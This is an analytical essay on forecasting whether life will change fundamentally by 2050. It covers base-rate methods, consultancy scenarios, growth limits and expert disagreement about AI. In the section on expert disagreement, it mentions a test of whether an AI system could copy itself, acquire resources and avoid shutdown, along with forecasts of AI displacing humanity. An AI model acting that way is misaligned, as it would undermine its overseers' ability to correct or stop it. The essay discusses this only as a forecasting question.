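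Historians of technology also disagree with the idea of constant acceleration. Bostrom cites Vaclav Smil, who thinks that the past six generations brought the fastest and deepest change in recorded history, but that the 1880s were the most innovative decade.

No change since 1900 would meet any of Bostrom's numerical thresholds, and he conceded that his definition was vague and arbitrary. A society with a life expectancy of 499 years would miss the lifespan threshold. So would a society where people lived to 150, never had to work and were all as clever as today's best scientists, though neither way of life would seem ordinary today. The second society could count only under the criterion for changes of similar magnitude, and Bostrom gave no rule for comparing the end of work with a roughly sevenfold increase in life expectancy.

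The probability that the human condition will have changed fundamentally by 2050 depends heavily on what counts as a fundamental change. The need for most paid work could plausibly end by then, but extending everyone's lifespan to 500 years is close to impossible without superintelligence. Two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen could still give very different probabilities because they set different thresholds.

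### Which routes depend on AI

| Route | Could it happen without much better AI? | How AI could help | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer life | Yes | Finding and designing treatments | Testing whether people live longer |
| Genetic enhancement | Yes | Identifying which variants matter | Children growing up |
| Brain emulation | Only very slowly | Tracing neurons and predicting their behaviour | Building microscopes and scanning brains |
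| Explosive growth | Almost certainly not | Replacing human labour | Construction and adoption |

The possible changes are therefore not independent. Suppose each of the four has a 10 percent chance of happening by 2050. If they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. If all four happened when superintelligence arrived and none happened otherwise, that chance would be only 10 percent.

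These changes depend on AI progress to different degrees. If AI progress stalled, explosive growth and brain emulation would become much less likely by 2050. A stall would have a much smaller effect on the chance of a drug that slows ageing, because biologists were making progress on ageing before modern AI existed. Forecasts of the number of genetically enhanced adults would hardly change, since even if superintelligence arrived in 2035, children born that year would be only 15 in 2050.

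## Why continuity is not a safe assumption

There are good arguments that life in 2050 will be much as it is now, but they are weaker than the popularity of this view suggests. Many people hold it because most of the ways the human condition could change are slow, and AI may fall short of expectations.

### The case for continuity

For most of history, continuity was the right forecast. Bostrom cites the economist Robert Heilbroner, who found that people in the first great civilizations imagined triumph and ruin but left no sign that they expected the material conditions of ordinary life to change. A medieval farmer who expected his grandchildren to plough with oxen was nearly always right. Even since 1950, someone who predicted each year that the human condition would be about the same a year later would have been right every time.

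People who predicted upheaval have a much worse record, from Ehrlich's famines to Simon's machines that would do any human job by 1985.

Institutions are also slow to adopt new technology. Some Japanese regulations required businesses to submit documents on floppy disks until 2024. Careers, buildings and laws last for decades. A doctor who qualified in 2026 at 26 will be only 50 in 2050.

For a radical change to happen, someone usually has to invent the technology, governments have to allow it, and most people have to adopt it. If each step has a 60 percent chance of happening by 2050, given that the earlier steps happen, the chance of all three is only about 22 percent.

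These arguments justify giving continuity a substantial probability, but each has a weakness. Small yearly changes add up, so success in predicting continuity one year ahead is weak evidence of success 24 years ahead. If someone in nineteenth-century England had predicted each year that the next would be much the same, they would also have been right almost every time. Yet England went from mostly rural to mostly urban by 1900. Jared Diamond calls the failure to notice such gradual change "creeping normalcy".

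When Wise checked American predictions from 1890 to 1940, predictions of upheaval and of stability were about equally accurate, so the failure of predicted upheavals doesn't show that predictions of stability are better. Each route to radical change takes several steps, but there are several routes, and continuity requires all of them to fail.

### A consultancy's view of 2050

*Beyond Tomorrow* (Lang, Iny and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group, describes four possible worlds of 2050 for business leaders. In "AI Abundance", governments agree on strict rules for AI, productivity rises sharply and people work 25 percent fewer hours. In "Battling Blocs", rival groups of countries trade less and arm themselves. In "Climate Coalition", extreme weather pushes governments to cooperate on carbon emissions. In "Digital Darwinism",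 corporations dominate a hotter and more unequal world.

In an article on the scenarios, the BCG Henderson Institute, a think tank, acknowledges that robots and AI could create a future almost beyond imagination, as Elon Musk has predicted. But it considers this "not the most likely trajectory" and expects the path to 2050 to be recognizable and "not far beyond historical norms". According to BCG, the world economy would grow by 1.8 to 5.0 percent a year in the four scenarios and reach 1.6 to 3.4 times its present size.

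| Measure | Historical range | Latest figure | Range in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economic growth, yearly average over 25 years | 1.0% to 4.8% since 1850 | 3.4% | 1.8% to 5.0% |
| Trade as a share of world output | 18% to 57% since 1870 | 57% | 35% to about 60% |
| Military spending as a share of world output | Peak of 6.2% in 1962 | 2.4% | Up to 7% |

The top of each scenario range is slightly above the historical maximum, so BCG allowed for some unprecedented outcomes. But its method made large departures from the past unlikely to appear in the scenarios. Lang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred trends, chose 20, and combined possible endpoints into four consistent stories. They used published projections for the figures where they could, and otherwise adjusted a mainstream forecast or combined historical trends, official commitments and expert judgement. Most mainstream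 economic projections leave out major breakthroughs and upheavals, so the scenarios' closeness to historical norms is weak evidence that 2050 will also be close to those norms.

Lang and colleagues discuss larger changes in a separate chapter, which lists ten shocks. These include a "Singularity" in which AI surpasses human reasoning and rapidly improves itself, a cure for ageing, AI and robots that replace most human labour, and a pathogen that infects 90 percent of humanity. They call such events unlikely but give no probabilities, and they don't suggest that leaders plan for them.

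Another reason for the exclusion, given in the appendix on methods, is that such events are "incompatible with business planning". That doesn't make them any less likely to happen, though ignoring them may be sensible for a company choosing where to build a factory.

The exclusion is hardest to defend for AI. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply roughly a one-in-three to one-in-two chance of AGI by 2050. AGI by the panel's standard would come close to one of the shocks BCG excludes, the replacement of most human labour. Lang and colleagues don't explain why they consider that shock so much less likely than the panel's answers suggest.

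BCG's scenarios also include some changes that are less ordinary than they look. In AI Abundance, companies run by AI agents have no human employees, and general-purpose robots transform industry from 2041. Yet 74 percent of people aged 25 to 54 are still in the labour force, compared with 80 percent now. In Digital Darwinism, people spend most of their working and leisure time in virtual reality. That comes close to Bostrom's criterion of near-complete control over sensory input for most people, so this recognizable future might count as posthuman.

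### Bostrom's argument against a static future

Bostrom used the term "static view" for the idea of a permanent plateau near the present level. Much of his argument against this view is no longer persuasive when the question is only about 2050.

The static view of humanity's future implies that humanity has just reached its final condition, at a time when change is exceptionally fast. One argument against this view is that the timing would be a strange coincidence. But someone can expect continuity until 2050 without believing that the present condition is final. Similarly, a fast-growing ten-year-old will be about the same height next week, even though she has almost certainly not reached her adult height.

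Permanent stasis would break with long-established trends, above all economic growth, which is a reason to doubt it. Over 24 years, however, the growth trend points to continuity. If the world economy grows by 3 percent a year, it will be about twice its present size at the end of 2050. It more than doubled in the 25 years to 2024, and the human condition stayed much the same. Growth alone would transform life by 2050 only if it accelerated sharply.

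His next reason was that people can already foresee technologies with profound effects, including virtual reality, surveillance, control of ageing, drugs that reshape mood and personality, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Progress on these has been uneven in the nearly two decades since he circulated the draft. Phones track where billions of people go, and AI has advanced enormously, but virtual reality and the control of ageing lag far behind. The list is good evidence that important new abilities are coming, but not that most people will have them by 2050.

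Bostrom then discussed the higher plateau, where technology advances much further before levelling off. He considered three things that might stop it there: physical laws, technical difficulty and human choice.

He saw nothing in physics that rules out a posthuman condition. If he is right, such a condition is possible, but that is not evidence of when it would occur.

Difficulty matters much more when forecasting for a near date. Bostrom argued that people will complete a path of many hard but achievable steps given enough time, and he wrote that he was "not so concerned with timescales". A forecaster of 2050 has to be concerned with them, because a long delay would be enough for continuity to hold until then.

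Difficulty would stop progress permanently only if further progress required enormously complex systems that fail if anything goes wrong and that engineers cannot build by trial and error or test in parts. Bostrom discussed the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that extra safety mechanisms can make a complex system less safe by adding new ways for it to fail. For instance, hiring more guards raises the chance that at least one of them is working for the attackers. Bostrom replied that such barriers would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route to progress. Slow progress on every route would be enough for continuity in 2050.

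People could also choose to restrict technology. Bostrom thought people were unlikely to give up technological development permanently, because the decision would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it might take surveillance or mind control so powerful that the human condition would change anyway. But a restriction that only has to last until 2050 is much easier to imagine. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and 30 years later nobody has credibly demonstrated cloning a person. Restraining AI would be harder, because many companies and governments expect to gain from it, but even a partial restriction could delay its development for some years.

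Suppose Bostrom's argument convinces someone that a fundamental change is certain to come within a given period, and she considers every year of that period equally likely. The chance that the change comes by the end of 2050 then depends on how long the period is.

| Change is certain within | Chance that it comes within 24 years |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 24% |
| 200 years | 12% |
| 500 years | 5% |
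| 1,000 years | 2.4% |

### Laplace's rule

Another way to estimate the chance of a fundamental break is to count how long people have gone without one. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its past record, even if it has never happened.

Suppose a break has the same chance p of happening every year, but nobody knows p. Before looking at the record, treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If p is the true value, the chance of n years without a break is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long quiet record makes high values of p less credible. Averaging over all the values, weighted by how well they fit the record, gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m years will also pass without a break. The chance of at least one break in that time is therefore

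m / (n + m + 1)

Industry was beginning to spread from Britain to other countries about 200 years ago. If that was the last fundamental break, the chance of another in the next 24 years is 24/(200 + 24 + 1), or about 11 percent. If the last break instead came 80 years ago, just after the first atomic bombs and electronic computers, the chance is 24/(80 + 24 + 1), or about 23 percent.

The two answers differ by a factor of two, although both come from applying the same formula to the same history. They differ because people disagree about what counts as a break, which is a version of the reference-class problem. Other starting points give even more varied results.

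| Last fundamental break | Years since then | Chance of another within 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of farming | About 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Spread of industry | 200 | 11% |
| First atomic bombs and computers | 80 | 23% |
| Release of ChatGPT | 4 | 83% |

The first and last rows are hard to defend, because the first is right only if industrialization didn't fundamentally change the human condition, and the last only if a chatbot already has. There is no formula for choosing between the middle rows. Someone who cares most about income and life expectancy has good reason to start with industrialization, and someone who cares most about humanity's power to destroy itself, to start in the 1940s.

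The result also depends on assuming that every value of p was equally likely at the start. Statisticians often start instead from the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. It lowers the two middle results to about 5.5 and 12 percent. The rule is therefore better for finding a rough range than for choosing between 11 and 23 percent.

A more serious weakness is that the rule treats a break as equally likely every year. A count of quiet years will underestimate the risk if AI is making a break more likely each year, and will overestimate the risk of a harmful break if stronger institutions or better medicine have made the world more stable.

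Laplace knew that such a count can't replace knowledge of causes. In his example, a person who knows only that the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years should give odds of about 1.8 million to one that it will rise tomorrow. He added that someone who understands why it rises should be far more confident. The rule likewise gives a person who knows nothing about AI, nuclear weapons or biology a starting estimate for 2050, which anyone who knows more should adjust.

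### Gott and the Berlin Wall

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same formula by a different argument. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He reasoned that his visit came at no special time, so he was equally likely to be seeing the wall at any point in its life.

That gave him a 50 percent chance of being there during the middle half of the wall's life. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the wall's life has passed, so it will last another three times its present age. At the end, three-quarters has passed, so it will last another third of its present age. He therefore estimated a 50 percent chance that the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, and he published the method in 1993.

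In general, if something has lasted n years and the moment of observation is random, the chance that it ends within the next m years is

m / (n + m)

For a human condition that has lasted 200 years, the chance that it ends within 24 years is 24/224, or about 11 percent. For one that has lasted 80 years, it is 24/104, or about 23 percent. The agreement with Laplace's rule doesn't make these figures more reliable, because both methods use only the length of the past record.

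Gott also applied his argument to the human species. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, there is a 95 percent chance that they will survive at least another 5,100 years or so, but no more than about 7.8 million. The chance of extinction by 2050 would be about 0.01 percent. Like the limits on natural extinction, this estimate doesn't cover newer dangers such as nuclear weapons.

Gott's method fails badly when better information is available. It gives a 12-year-old dog an even chance of living to 24, which anyone who knows about dogs can reject. The physicist Carlton Caves, one of Gott's main critics, used elderly dogs to make this point.

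The moment of observation may not be random, either. A wedding guest would be wrong to predict from the marriage's age that it will probably end by the next morning, because guests come to see the beginning. People in 2026 ask how long the human condition will last partly because AI is advancing quickly. If they are more likely to ask shortly before a real break, Gott's formula underestimates the chance of one. But if they ask whenever a new technology causes excitement, usually no break will follow, and the formula's estimate may be about right or even too high.

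### The limits of steady growth

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* argues that steady growth seems normal only because people look at such a short period. Growth looks regular on a graph of the world economy since 1950, but a graph that starts in 5000 BC shows almost no growth for thousands of years and then a steep rise. BCG's historical range for economic growth starts in 1850, so its "historical norms" also come from the exceptional, fast-growing part of the record.

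Karnofsky then shows that the present pace must end. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it will be

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. There are probably fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms in the galaxy, and people couldn't leave it in that time, because it is more than 100,000 light years across. Every atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's entire world economy.

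He expects one of three things to happen. Growth could fade as people run out of new ideas and resources. It could accelerate until it reaches physical limits, perhaps because AI or digital people do the research. Or a catastrophe could set civilization back so far that it never returns to today's growth.

Some readers objected that economic value can grow without using more material, because a better song or medicine can contain the same number of atoms as a worse one. Karnofsky addressed this objection in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. In the original essay, he had already said he could imagine such an economy, but only if life and society changed far more than they have in all of history. So even if growth could continue for 8,200 years, the human condition could not stay the same.

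Energy limits how long economic growth can continue. The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 trillion watts. If this rate increased by 2.3 percent a year, it would grow tenfold each century and, in about 400 years, exceed the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An economy can grow faster than its energy use by becoming more efficient, but at some point further growth requires more energy.

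Both limits are far beyond 2050. At 2.3 percent a year, energy use would be only about 1.7 times its present level after 24 years, which is physically possible. If the present pace of growth were equally likely to end at any time in the next 8,200 years, the chance of it ending in the next 24 would be 0.3 percent. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky responds to readers who say they will worry in a few thousand years. He says he tries to think like an observer who is billions of years old, to whom the present growth rate has only just begun. That is a good reason to find the present era remarkable, but 24 years is an even smaller part of the observer's timescale.

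Karnofsky's evidence about acceleration is more relevant to this century. He cites David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, whose curve fitted to past economic growth reaches infinity before 2100. Growth can't be infinite, so Karnofsky takes the result as a sign that the economy might grow as fast as physically possible. But Roodman's choice of curve is disputed, and like Hanson's growth modes, the curve is better evidence that growth can accelerate than that it will by 2050.

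### The end of history illusion

People may also expect too little change because they find change hard to imagine. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) tested this in the beliefs that more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68 held about themselves. Most were visitors to the website of a French television show.

In the first study, 7,519 people rated their own personality. The researchers randomly chose some to answer again as they would have ten years earlier, and others to answer as they expected to in ten years. They then compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30. At every age, people expected to change less than the older group remembered changing.

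The same pattern appeared for values, such as the importance of success or security, and for preferences. In another study, people aged 18 to 64 said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years. Others said they would pay only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

The gap could mean that people exaggerate how much they have changed. To check this, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate study that measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans about nine years apart. They calculated how closely each pair of ratings agreed, on a scale where 1 means no change. The score was 0.52 for actual change in that study, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. People therefore seemed to remember their past change accurately but predict too little future change.

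Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, was not convinced, because Quoidbach and colleagues had not followed the people who made the predictions and the American study used a different personality questionnaire. People's answers also vary a little each time they fill in a questionnaire, so comparing two sittings years apart will make their personalities seem to have changed more than they did. Jarrett also considered the concert test unfair, since people may already have seen their old favourite band several times or disliked its later albums.

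Later studies haven't settled the matter. Harris and Busseri (2019) used three rounds of a survey of 2,390 American adults to compare the life satisfaction that people predicted with what they later reported. They found that most people were accurate or expected too much change. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, by Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, examined the same data and concluded that people systematically expect too little change. Part of the dispute is about whether to study averages or individuals. If half of a group becomes two points happier and the other half two points less happy, the average stays the same even though everyone's satisfaction has changed.

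The illusion may be limited to certain subjects. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime. They thought personality changed less than nearly all the others, including health and income. Data on almost 167,000 people in four countries showed that personality changed about as much as the other characteristics, and often more. Wright and colleagues think this mistaken belief in stability may be unique to personality. None of these studies tested whether people also underestimate changes in society, and if the mistake is unique to personality, it is poor evidence that they do.

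A statistical objection to the original experiments is more useful for thinking about 2050. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, as Big Think reports, points out that a person can expect to change without knowing how. Suppose someone has a 40 percent chance of changing each of five preferences (music, food, holidays, hobbies and best friend) over ten years. Her best guess for each is that it will stay the same. But if the changes are independent, the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. She can therefore reasonably answer "the same" five times and still expect to change. Quoidbach and colleagues partly avoided this problem in a follow-up with 1,163 people, who rated only how much they had changed or would change overall. People still expected less change than older people remembered.

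The same arithmetic applies to the ten shocks that BCG set aside. If each had a 5 percent chance of happening by 2050 and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The chance of a fundamental change would be lower, because some of the shocks, such as cheap desalination, would leave the human condition much as it is, and several of the others depend on AI and so are not independent. Still, even if each shock is unlikely, it could be a mistake to assume that none will happen.

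## Putting probabilities on very different futures

The 5 percent chance given to each of those ten shocks was made up as an example. Some economists think that every probability for the distant future is just as arbitrary, and that people would reason better without such numbers. If they are right, forecasters cannot combine ordinary growth, superintelligence and collapse in one forecast for 2050.

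### The case against numbers

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight drew a distinction similar to the one Keynes drew in 1937 between roulette and truly uncertain matters. Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down next year, but it knows roughly how many in 10,000 will. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that there is no such group. Society in 2050 is uncertain in this sense, because nobody can observe a hundred versions of 2050 and count the ones with superintelligent machines.

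Knight weakened the objection by conceding that when someone faces a single decision, it makes no practical difference whether they can measure the odds. They turn their opinion into something like "three chances in five" and treat it like any other probability.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that rational people need consistent probabilities for everything. Suppose Dan thinks there is a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and also a 60 percent chance that it won't arrive by then. He would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AGI arrives by 2050, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If he buys both, he spends $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

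In *Radical Uncertainty*, a summary of his book with Mervyn King, Kay (2020) answers that rational people don't bet on most things. Dan can refuse both tickets and say "I don't know". That would often be wise, because a person who offers a bet probably knows more about it than he does.

Even if Dan refuses the tickets, he can't avoid every choice that depends on what 2050 is like. If he is 42, he has to decide how much to save for retirement, and saving nothing is also a decision. But his choice doesn't necessarily reveal an exact credence, since he might save the same amount whether he thought the chance of AGI was 10 percent or 50 percent.

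Kay's main example is covid-19. In a book published in March 2020, he and King had written that the world must expect an epidemic caused by a virus that did not yet exist. Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how likely it was that a pandemic would start in Wuhan in December 2019. But that question is very specific. Someone in 2018 could have made a rough estimate of how soon another pandemic might come from the four influenza pandemics since 1900, or about one every 30 years. The possibilities that matter most for 2050 are also broad, but several of them, including AGI and human extinction, have no such record of past cases.

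In *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (2020), the science writer Tom Chivers thought Kay and King had mistaken bad uses of numbers for a fault in numbers themselves. He pointed out that forecasters can give a probability to outcomes they haven't named. In one forecast of Bolivia's 2020 presidential election, superforecasters divided 97 percent among four named candidates and gave 3 percent to "someone else or another outcome". Kay and King thought "I don't know" was the sensible answer to whether there would be another global financial crisis within ten years. Chivers suggested starting from a base rate of 20 percent per decade, because there had been two such crises in the past century, and adjusting from there.

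His reply is convincing for elections, because forecasters can make hundreds of similar predictions and check their calibration within a few years. Knight had similarly noticed that even when each situation is unique, the errors in one person's judgements show some regularity when those judgements are grouped together. But for 2050 the checks come too late to help, and the probability of "another outcome" would have to be much higher than 3 percent.

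A compromise is to use two numbers instead of one. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and three unseen sides that might also have stars. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 (called Belief) and at most 4/6 (called Plausibility). The gap between them comes from ignorance rather than chance. A range describes what is known about AI more accurately than a single figure, but it can leave a decision open. If a safety measure is worth adopting only when the risk is above 10 percent, a range from 1 to 40 percent doesn't settle whether to adopt it.

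### Why planners have to predict anyway

Bostrom replied to Crow and Sarewitz that every way of preparing for the future depends on prediction. His reply also applies to people who reject probabilities. In a note to his essay, he extended the point to everyday actions, such as lifting a glass because you predict that drinking will quench your thirst.

The reply shows that planners can't avoid prediction, but it doesn't show that they need numerical probabilities. The thirsty person, for example, doesn't need a percentage. The reply also doesn't help anyone decide which predictions about 2050 are good enough to rely on. Crow and Sarewitz could accept that a flood-control agency has to predict that floods will continue and still doubt that anyone can predict society in 2050.

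Kay's advice also involves prediction. He recommends that people form a "reference narrative", a realistic account of how they expect things to go, then look for events that might derail it and choose a plan that could survive them. To decide which events to look for, they have to judge which are more plausible. Few companies prepare for an alien invasion, for example, although one would derail most business plans. Bostrom agreed that flexible and robust plans are often wise. He and Kay differ over whether to express judgements of plausibility as numbers. The main reason to do so is that other people can then check whether the judgements are consistent.

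### A weighted mixture

A forecaster who takes several very different futures seriously can describe each one separately, give each a weight, and combine them. Statisticians call the result a mixture. The weights in the following example are invented for illustration.

| Future | Weight | World output in 2050 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, averaging 1 to 4 percent a year | 70% | 1.3 to 2.6 |
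| Radical rise, averaging 7 to 18 percent a year | 25% | 5 to 53 |
| Collapse or extinction | 5% | 0 to 0.5 |

Every growth rate within a range is equally likely, and so is every level of output in a collapse. The highest rate, 18 percent a year, comes from a scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) where AI raises growth from about 2 percent. The paper's other scenarios range from an effect of about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth of 30 percent or more.

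The chance that output ends up below some level x is the weighted sum of the chances within each future:

P(below x) = 0.70 × P(below x if growth is ordinary) + 0.25 × P(below x if it is radical) + 0.05 × P(below x in a collapse)

In a set of 1,000 imagined worlds, ranked from lowest to highest output, the first 50 have collapsed, the next 700 have grown normally, and the last 250 have become enormously richer. The median, world number 500, is the 450th of the 700 ordinary worlds. Its output has grown by about 2.9 percent a year and is twice the present level.

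The top 10 percent of outcomes (worlds 901 to 1,000) are all radical, with output at least 21 times today's. The bottom 2.5 percent (worlds 1 to 25) are all collapsed or extinct. A forecaster who reported only the median would seem to expect a future much like the present, even though she gives a 30 percent chance to a completely different one.

The mean is even more misleading. It is about 6.5 times present output, more than three times the median, because the richest worlds raise the average so much. Changing the weights affects the median, the mean and the extremes differently.

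| Ordinary / radical / collapse | Lowest fortieth below | Median | Highest tenth above | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 25 / 5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 21 | 6.5 |
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 46 / 49 / 5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 33 | 11 |
| 44 / 51 / 5 | 0.25 | 5.3 | 34 | 11 |

Cutting the probability of radical growth from 25 to 8 percent barely changes the median, but it lowers the 90th percentile from 21 to 2.5. The mean in the 8 percent row is 3.3, which falls between the ordinary and radical ranges and so matches no possible outcome in the example. In the last two rows, moving two percentage points from ordinary to radical growth more than doubles the median. Near that point, two forecasters with almost identical views could publish very different central forecasts.

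A realistic forecast would also include outcomes between the three ranges, which would make the jump less sudden. But any forecast that combines very different possibilities has this problem to some degree, so the weights and the separate ranges are more informative than any single summary.

### Futures with a common cause

The three futures in the mixture exclude one another, so they can't be independent. If output has collapsed in 2050, it hasn't also risen tenfold. The boom and the catastrophe are also linked because advanced AI could cause either one. Evidence that advanced AI is coming therefore makes both more likely and ordinary growth less likely.

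Suppose the forecaster gives a 40 percent chance to AGI arriving by 2050. These invented figures are consistent with her original weights:

| | Ordinary | Radical rise | Collapse or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives (40%) | 37% | 55% | 8% |
| If it doesn't (60%) | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Combined | 70% | 25% | 5% |

Her combined probability of a radical rise, for instance, is 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 5 = 25 percent. If she learned that AGI would not arrive in time, her probability of ordinary growth would rise from 70 to 92 percent, and her probability of collapse would fall as well. If she revised only the probability of a radical rise, her estimate of the risk of collapse would be too high.

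The same dependence affects forecasts of different subjects. A planner might take an employment forecast from one report and an economic growth forecast from another. If the first assumes little progress in AI and the second assumes a great deal, the combination describes a world that neither forecaster considers likely.

### Conditional forecasts

Each row of that table is a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if another event occurs first. These forecasts are useful because a single number doesn't show the reasons behind it.

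World life expectancy, about 73 years in 2024, is a good example. Here are three imaginary forecasters who agree that it would be 77 in 2050 without AGI:

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI by 2050 | Life expectancy with AGI | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 40% | 90 | 82 |
| Finn | 10% | 90 | 78 |
| Grace | 40% | 80 | 78 |

Finn and Grace publish the same figure, 78, but for different reasons. Finn thinks AGI would transform medicine but probably won't come in time. Grace thinks it may well come, but that trials and treatment would still take years. If AGI arrived in 2035, Finn would raise his forecast by about 12 years and Grace hers by about two. Eva's combined figure is 82, which she doesn't expect with or without AGI.

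Forecasts of life expectancy with and without AGI can differ for reasons other than AGI's effect. AGI is more likely to arrive if the world avoids a major war and stays rich enough to pay for research, and people would probably live longer under those conditions anyway. The arrival date also matters, since AGI in 2049 would have almost no time to affect death rates by 2050. If AGI killed everyone, there would be no life expectancy to report, so a forecaster has to state the chance of that separately.

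In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists gave probabilities to three levels of AI ability in 2030, then predicted the American economy in 2050 under each. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and in the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the moderate scenario 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent, leaving 39 percent for the slow one.

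InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* lists their median forecasts for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050. It would be 59.2 percent in the slow scenario, 57.0 percent in the moderate one and 55.0 percent in the rapid one, compared with 62.6 percent in 2025. Weighting these by the probabilities gives

0.39 × 59.2 + 0.47 × 57.0 + 0.14 × 55.0 ≈ 57.6

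which is close to the 58 percent that economists predicted without any condition. Medians don't have to combine this neatly, but the match suggests that the economists were fairly consistent.

Even if the experts in the survey agreed about how capable AI would be in 2030, nearly all of their disagreement about the economy would remain. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), differences between the AI scenarios accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variance in their forecasts. For example, Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that if progress is rapid, economists expect annual growth of 3.5 percent by 2050 and AI experts expect 5.3 percent. Over 24 years, those rates would make the economy 2.3 and 3.5 times as large.

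The median economist's 80 percent interval for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 percent a year. That leaves about a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent, the lowest rate in the radical part of the illustrative mixture. The rapid scenario has a probability of 14 percent, so it adds only about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of a radical rise. Economists would therefore probably consider the illustrative weight of 25 percent far too high. But the scenarios describe AI in 2030, and a world with slow progress until then could still develop AGI in the 2040s. Some researchers also consider extreme growth much more likely. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's paper.

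### Disagreement that argument doesn't remove

Careful people may still assign different probabilities to the same futures after much discussion. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start with the same credences, know one another's current credences, and know that everyone else is rational. Real people start from different assumptions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree about 2050.

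*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a small follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that tested how far discussion can narrow disagreement. The researchers recruited eleven AI specialists who were concerned about the technology and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts.

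The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Besides extinction, this included a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. By the end, the sceptics' median was almost unchanged at 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's had fallen only from 25 to 20 percent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather than because of the debate.

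Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues give a worked example of a good crux for a concerned person whose credence in catastrophe is 25 percent. She thinks the event in question has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, her credence will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, her credence will rise to 29.7 percent. The two possibilities average out to her present view:

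0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25

If a forecaster expected the answer to a question to lower her credence on average, she should lower it now. She can still expect the answer to bring her credence closer to someone else's, because the two of them may change their credences by different amounts.

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would worry them. Concerned participants said they would worry less if several more years passed without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which feature heavily in public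 debate, were less useful for narrowing it.

The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out many large animals. Events by 2030 are unlikely to show which starting point is better.

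Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't represent experts in general, and such stubbornness isn't universal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34 percent reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which isn't possible for questions about 2100.

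A reader who combines the two groups' forecasts also has to choose how to average them, and that choice can affect the result as much as the forecasts do. The simple average of 0.12 percent and 20 percent is about 10 percent, which is right for someone who thinks one group is correct but has no idea which. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, as some forecasters prefer, gives only 1.7 percent.

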